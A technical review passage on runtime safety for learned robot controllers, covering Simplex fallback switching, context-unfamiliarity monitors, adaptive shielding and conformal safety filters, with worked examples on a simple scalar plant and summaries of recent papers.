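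The best-known form of fallback is the Simplex architecture. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes it as letting an uncertified high-performance controller run the plant as long as a verified one could still recover it. A decision module checks this at every step and switches to the verified controller when the state might otherwise leave that controller's region of attraction. Safety then does not depend on the learned policy, so the verifier can ignore the policy's encoder and weights. Rohrs and colleagues accepted adaptive algorithms on similar terms in 1985.

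The argument has three conditions:

- The alarm comes while recovery is still possible.
- The fallback can recover from every state in which it may take over, in every context.
- Switching does no harm of its own.

Jäger and colleagues prefer switching between controllers over using a safety filter or blending the controllers' actions. A safety filter changes the proposed action as little as necessary, but it usually has to solve an optimization problem in every control period, and near the boundary it can turn on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. Blending mixes the two controllers' actions, but the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, blending their actions may cause a collision.

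### Finding a fallback that covers every context

Suppose b in the plant x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t) can be any constant from 0.2 to 8, and x has to stay between −5 and 5. The controller u = −kx needs k above 1 when b = 0.2 and below 0.275 when b = 8, so no single gain k can serve as the fallback.

The fallback needs only two gains: k = 0.25, which stabilizes the plant for b between 0.8 and 8.8, and k = 1.05, which stabilizes it for b between 0.19 and 2.10. It should try the lower gain first, because at b = 0.2 that gain makes the state grow by only 15% in a step, while the higher gain at b = 8 multiplies the state by −7.2. If the state has not shrunk by at least 5% after one step, b is at most 1 and the fallback changes to k = 1.05. Without noise, this brings x to zero for every constant b from 0.2 to 8. The fallback also infers one bit about the context, and the proof covers that inference.

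A fixed controller with memory can cover the range too. The controller

u(t) = 0.7 u(t−1) − 0.4 x(t)

stabilizes every constant b between 0.15 and 9.35. The state shrinks by only about 8% per step in the long run, whereas a controller that knows b brings it to zero in one step. This is the usual reason for keeping the learned policy as the main controller. Neither fallback works for a negative b, so the verifier still has to state and defend a set of plants.

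Jäger and colleagues certify several fallbacks in advance for a path-following wheeled robot. They divide the ranges of parameters and states into pieces. For each fallback, a contraction proof establishes a core region, and a reachability calculation extends it with states guaranteed to reach the core. During operation, the decision module uses the stored results to construct the region for the current context, and it can switch between fallbacks. The module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. In their tests, it kept the robot safe under injected faults and while a controller trained by imitation was driving. If the context were hidden, such a module would need a proven interval for it, because a wrong estimate could select a region that is too large.

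### How long the alarm can take

Suppose b = 8 and the encoder's limit holds b̂ at 4, so the adaptive controller applies u = −0.3x. Each step then multiplies the state by −1.2. Starting from x = 1, the state's magnitude is 4.30 after eight steps and 5.16 after nine, so the fallback must take over after eight steps at the latest. A monitor that needs 16 steps of new data raises the alarm when the state is already 18.5 times its initial size, and one that needs 50 steps raises it when the state is about 9,100 times its initial size.

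The deadline depends on how far the context lies outside the range. At b = 7.5 the state grows by only 5% per step and crosses the limit on step 33, so the monitor that needs 16 steps would respond in time. A test in this milder context would make that monitor look adequate.

The time available to raise the alarm also depends on how the fallback with memory is initialized. If it starts with u(t−1) set to zero, its first action at b = 8 doubles the size of the state, so the alarm must come while |x| is at most 2.5. That leaves five steps instead of eight. If the fallback starts with the input that the plant last received, its first action reduces the state by 40%, and all eight steps are available. The certificate therefore has to specify how the fallback initializes its memory.

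The decision module can also avoid the detection problem by checking the state instead of the context. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a module that switches to the fallback when the state predicted one step ahead would leave the safe region. With the two-gain fallback, that region is |x| ≤ 4.35, which leaves room for the state to grow by 15%. Since b is unknown, the prediction must cover every b from 0.2 to 8. Under u = −0.3x, the next state is then at most 1.2|x|, and the module hands over when |x| = 4.30, just inside the safe region.

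This check can be very conservative when little has been proven about the context. If b̂ = 0.2, the main controller proposes u = −6x, which is exactly right if b = 0.2 but would multiply the state by −46.8 if b = 8, so the module must reject this action whenever |x| exceeds 0.093. If b were proven to be at most 0.5, the module could accept the action up to |x| = 2.4.

The rule for returning control to the main controller also matters. Suppose the main controller resumes whenever |x| falls below 1. At b = 8 the state then grows to more than 4, the fallback brings it back below 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The state stays within its limit but never settles. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* requires the fallback to keep control for a minimum time, the dwell time, so that the plant stabilizes first. This prevents harm from rapid switching, such as the growth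 in the two-matrix plant, but it would not end the cycle here, because the main controller is still wrong when it resumes. A stable plant is also not evidence that the context has become familiar, since the fallback may be stabilizing it.

### Signals for the monitor

For most robots, nobody has a proven region like |x| ≤ 4.35 for every context, so designers look for signs that the context is unfamiliar. One sign is a large prediction error from a dynamics model. At b = 8 and x = 1, a model that uses b̂ = 4 predicts a next state of 0, but the actual next state is −1.2. Disturbances are at most 0.01, so this error is obvious after one step.

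A prediction error can also follow a harmless change inside the training range. If b jumps from 1 to 2, the next prediction is wrong, but the one-step estimate corrects itself immediately. To avoid false alarms, the monitor could wait for the encoder's estimate to adjust, which takes up to 50 steps if the encoder averages over 50. A faster test checks whether any b from 0.2 to 4 explains the last step. At b = 8, no value in that range explains it once |u| exceeds 0.005, so the monitor raises an alarm. A jump within the range causes no alarm.

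This test can miss a failure that resembles a familiar context. In the earlier example, where the controller mistook a constant push for a weak actuator, the two steps imply b = 0.25 and then b = 0.79. Both values lie in the training range, so the test raises no alarm if b is allowed to jump between steps. An accurate prediction also does not guarantee a good action. If a separate model correctly identified b = 8 but the policy's gain stayed at 0.3, the prediction error would be zero while the state grew by 20% per step.

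The size of the error can also set a safety margin directly. In *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees*, Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026) measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model assigned to the latest observation, and tighten each safety constraint in proportion to it. Their guarantees assume that the estimation error stays bounded and that the model changes gradually, which an abrupt change of context may violate. The margin also needs a lower limit, because surprise can be negative, which would loosen the constraint. For example, surprise is about −3.7 for a correct prediction of one variable with a standard deviation of 0.01.

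Another signal is disagreement among several estimates, which GRAM uses to determine when to move towards its robust latent value. But the estimates can agree and still be wrong. If five encoders all limit b̂ to the training range, all five return 4 at b = 8 and their disagreement is zero. Encoders without this limit may still extrapolate in the same way if they trained on the same data.

*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) proposes a gradual alternative to a hard switch. The policy's risk level depends on how accurately the encoder has estimated the context, so the policy is cautious early in deployment and becomes more efficient later. The encoder multiplies one normal distribution per observed transition. If two transitions suggest latent values of 0 and 10, each with variance 1, the product has mean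 5 and variance 0.5. Because the variance falls even when the evidence conflicts, a controller cannot detect an unfamiliar context from the variance alone.

A monitor can also measure how far the recent history lies from the training data. This needs no dynamics model, but it can't distinguish harmless novelty from harmful novelty. At b = 5, for example, the history is new but the adaptive controller still works well. One earlier safety filter treats unfamiliar regions of its latent space as failures. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) object in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that this can keep a system out of safe regions.

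The distance may also rise too slowly. Eight steps after b changes to 8, a 50-step window still contains 42 steps from before the change. The distance stays small when an unfamiliar plant produces a familiar history, which can happen near rest or with the constant push.

Lowering the threshold for any of these signals triggers the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. If 1% of ordinary histories exceed the threshold and the controller acts 100 times per second, the monitor raises one false alarm per second on average. The fallback and the switching rule must also be safe when false alarms are this frequent.

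### Adaptive Shielding

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, combine an inferred context with a check on each action. Their function encoder predicts the next state as

ŝ(t+1) = b₁ g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a),

where the functions g are neural networks that stay fixed after training. During operation, a least-squares calculation fits the coefficients b₁ to b_k to recent transitions. The coefficients serve as the inferred context for both the policy and the check, which the paper calls a shield.

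On the small plant, g₁ = x and g₂ = u would be enough, with coefficients 1.2 and b. The fit could then find b = 8 even if training had only covered values up to 4. But the fit needs varied inputs, because data recorded under a fixed gain does not determine the two coefficients separately.

Training adds a term to the policy's objective that discourages actions with a high expected future cost. In use, the shield works as follows:

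1. If the robot is far enough from any hazard that one step cannot reach it, the policy acts without a check.
2. Otherwise the policy proposes several actions, and the function encoder predicts the next state for each.
3. The shield calculates the predicted safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle beyond the required minimum. It then subtracts 2LΓ, where L limits how fast the margin can change with position and Γ is a bound on the prediction error. The factor 2 allows for errors in the positions of both the robot and the obstacle.
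4. The shield picks at random among the best-scoring actions with a positive result. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest score.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the bound Γ using recent errors as they arrive, so unlike the basic method, it does not need the new data to resemble the old.

The theorem bounds the average cost rate, the long-run share of steps on which the robot violates the safety condition:

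average cost rate ≤ δ + ε̄ (1 − δ).

Here δ is the allowed probability that a prediction error exceeds Γ, and ε̄ is the long-run fraction of steps on which the shield predicts that no action is safe. The experiments use δ = 2%, which gives a bound of 2% if the shield always finds a safe action and 11.8% if it finds none on a tenth of the steps.

The theorem assumes that the error stays below Γ with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, but adaptive conformal prediction controls only how often this happens on average over time. This gap is easy to repair by bounding the average violation rate. If the unchecked steps are safe, a violation can occur only when the prediction error exceeds Γ or no proposed action passes the check. The average violation rate is therefore at most the sum of the average rates of these two events, and the method controls the first. A more practical limitation is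 that the shield collects data for the first 100 steps of each episode without using Γ. These steps don't affect a limit over infinitely many steps, but they make up a tenth of a 1,000-step episode and occur when the robot has the least data about its context. An unfamiliar context may also let the robot move further in one step than the distance check in item 1 allows for.

The theorem does not guarantee that ε̄ is small. The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead and has no certified fallback. Suppose b = 1, |u| cannot exceed 1, and the limit on |x| is 8. From x = 5.5, which is outside the region |x| < 5b given earlier, the state is certain to diverge. But a one-step shield would still find a safe action on each of the next nine steps and would find none on the tenth. A Simplex module would have switched before the state reached 5.

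Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each. In training, they scaled five hidden parameters (gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction) by factors of 0.3 to 1.7. In the unseen conditions, the factors were 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5, and three of the four tasks had two additional hazards. One task used only the higher range for damping, because low damping made the simulator unstable. Unlike the new method, the six comparison algorithms received the true parameters.

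Kwon and colleagues plot return against cost rate for unseen parameters. They report that the modified training and the shield together achieved a high return and a low cost rate in all tasks. Some comparison methods also had low cost rates, but their returns were low. On unseen parameters, the function encoder predicted the next state about as accurately as models that received the true parameters. The results also held for a simulated running robot with 14 hidden parameters.

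In a sensitivity test with ten proposed actions per step, however, adding both components to the base algorithm lowered the cost rate in four of the eight robot-task combinations and raised it in the other four. Each result averaged three training runs, and many of the differences were small. Kwon and colleagues attribute the inconsistency partly to large prediction errors, which make the safety scores unreliable. They recommend using the shield as one of several layers and reporting how often it intervenes.

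### Average error rates and safety at every step

An average violation rate of 2% is a weak guarantee for a walking robot. At 100 actions per second, it allows two violations per second, and one fall may end the run. Even if failures were independent from step to step, a 99% chance of an hour without a failure would require a failure probability below about 3 in 100 million per step.

An earlier method shows how little an average says about a short emergency. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, switch from a fast policy to a cautious one when a predicted risk plus an error margin q exceeds a threshold. If the last prediction error was larger than q, the margin rises by η(1 − α). Otherwise it falls by ηα. With errors between 0 and B, the share of errors above the margin in any window of W steps is at most

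α + (B + η)/(ηW).

They set α to 10% in simulation and η to about a tenth of B, which makes the bound 10% + 11/W. Over 1,000 steps this is 11.1%. For 12 steps or fewer it exceeds 100%, so on the small plant at b = 8, the bound allows every prediction to be wrong until the state crosses its limit on the ninth step. The safety argument also assumes that the cautious policy is "eventually safe", meaning that errors become rare enough if it stays in control for long enough.

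Both policies had trained at 20 to 30 m/s. In 40-second simulated highway runs where cars could drive at up to 50 m/s, the fast policy lasted an average of 13.3 seconds before a collision or the end of the run. The switching policy lasted an average of 34.9 seconds by driving at 25 m/s instead of 36 m/s. At the same collision frequency, it also drove faster than switching rules based on ensembles and other uncertainty measures. A policy trained with the margin q as an input lasted only 20.1 seconds. Huang and colleagues suspect that it never learned what to do when q was large, because q was always small in training. A context-conditioned policy that receives a measure of its own uncertainty could likewise fail to learn how to respond to high uncertainty.

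Huriot and colleagues apply the idea to a learned safety filter. The filter uses a neural network to estimate how close a proposed action would bring the system to an unavoidable failure. If the estimate is too low, a learned safe policy replaces the task policy. Filters of this kind normally use a fixed threshold, which is unreliable where the estimate is wrong. The new method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, raises the threshold by a quantile of the past overestimates of safety. It adjusts the level of that quantile by

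α(t+1) = α(t) + λ (α − err(t)),

where err(t) is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the quantile and 0 otherwise. After an error α(t) falls, which makes the filter more cautious.

The share of errors over T steps differs from the target α by at most a constant divided by T. That constant is 17 for the values used in one experiment, α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, if α(t) starts at 0.2. The bound on the error rate then falls below 100% only after 21 steps. A filter could also meet the 20% target by being extremely cautious on four steps out of five and wrong on every fifth. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft and say that it does not certify the safe policy. Early violations are part of the method because they make it more cautious.

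The theorem limits errors as a share of all steps. Huriot and colleagues also state that at least 1 − α of the steps taken by the task policy satisfy the safety condition, but this does not follow if the safe policy acts on many steps. In one of their tests with α = 0.2, the task policy acted on 576 of 1,000 steps. If all the permitted errors fell on those steps, they would make up 35% of them. The safety condition is also based on the network's estimates, not actual collisions, so a mistake that affects successive estimates equally may go undetected.

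In that test, a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. A step counts as unsafe if the network's safety estimate was negative.

| Controller | Unsafe steps | Steps under the safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive threshold, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
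| Adaptive threshold, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

Adaptation removed most of the unsafe steps that remained with a fixed threshold, with little extra use of the safe policy. But with either kind of filter, the car reached at most about a fifth as many goals as it did without one, and even the most cautious version had about 20 unsafe steps per run. In a simpler driving task, the unfamiliar condition was a random change to speed and steering at every step. The adaptive filter again had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed one. When both speed and steering varied, it had 2.4 per run of about 600 steps, compared with 3.4 for the fixed filter. Because the changes were new at every step, this test measures tolerance of noise, not recognition of a lasting change such as a heavier load.

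Changing the threshold also changes which states the system visits. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal prediction to adjust the switching threshold of a learned filter. Because the resulting runs no longer follow the distribution of the calibration data, it verifies safety again on runs with the new threshold. Anyone verifying a context-conditioned policy that has a monitor should likewise test the final combination of policy, monitor, threshold and fallback on new runs.
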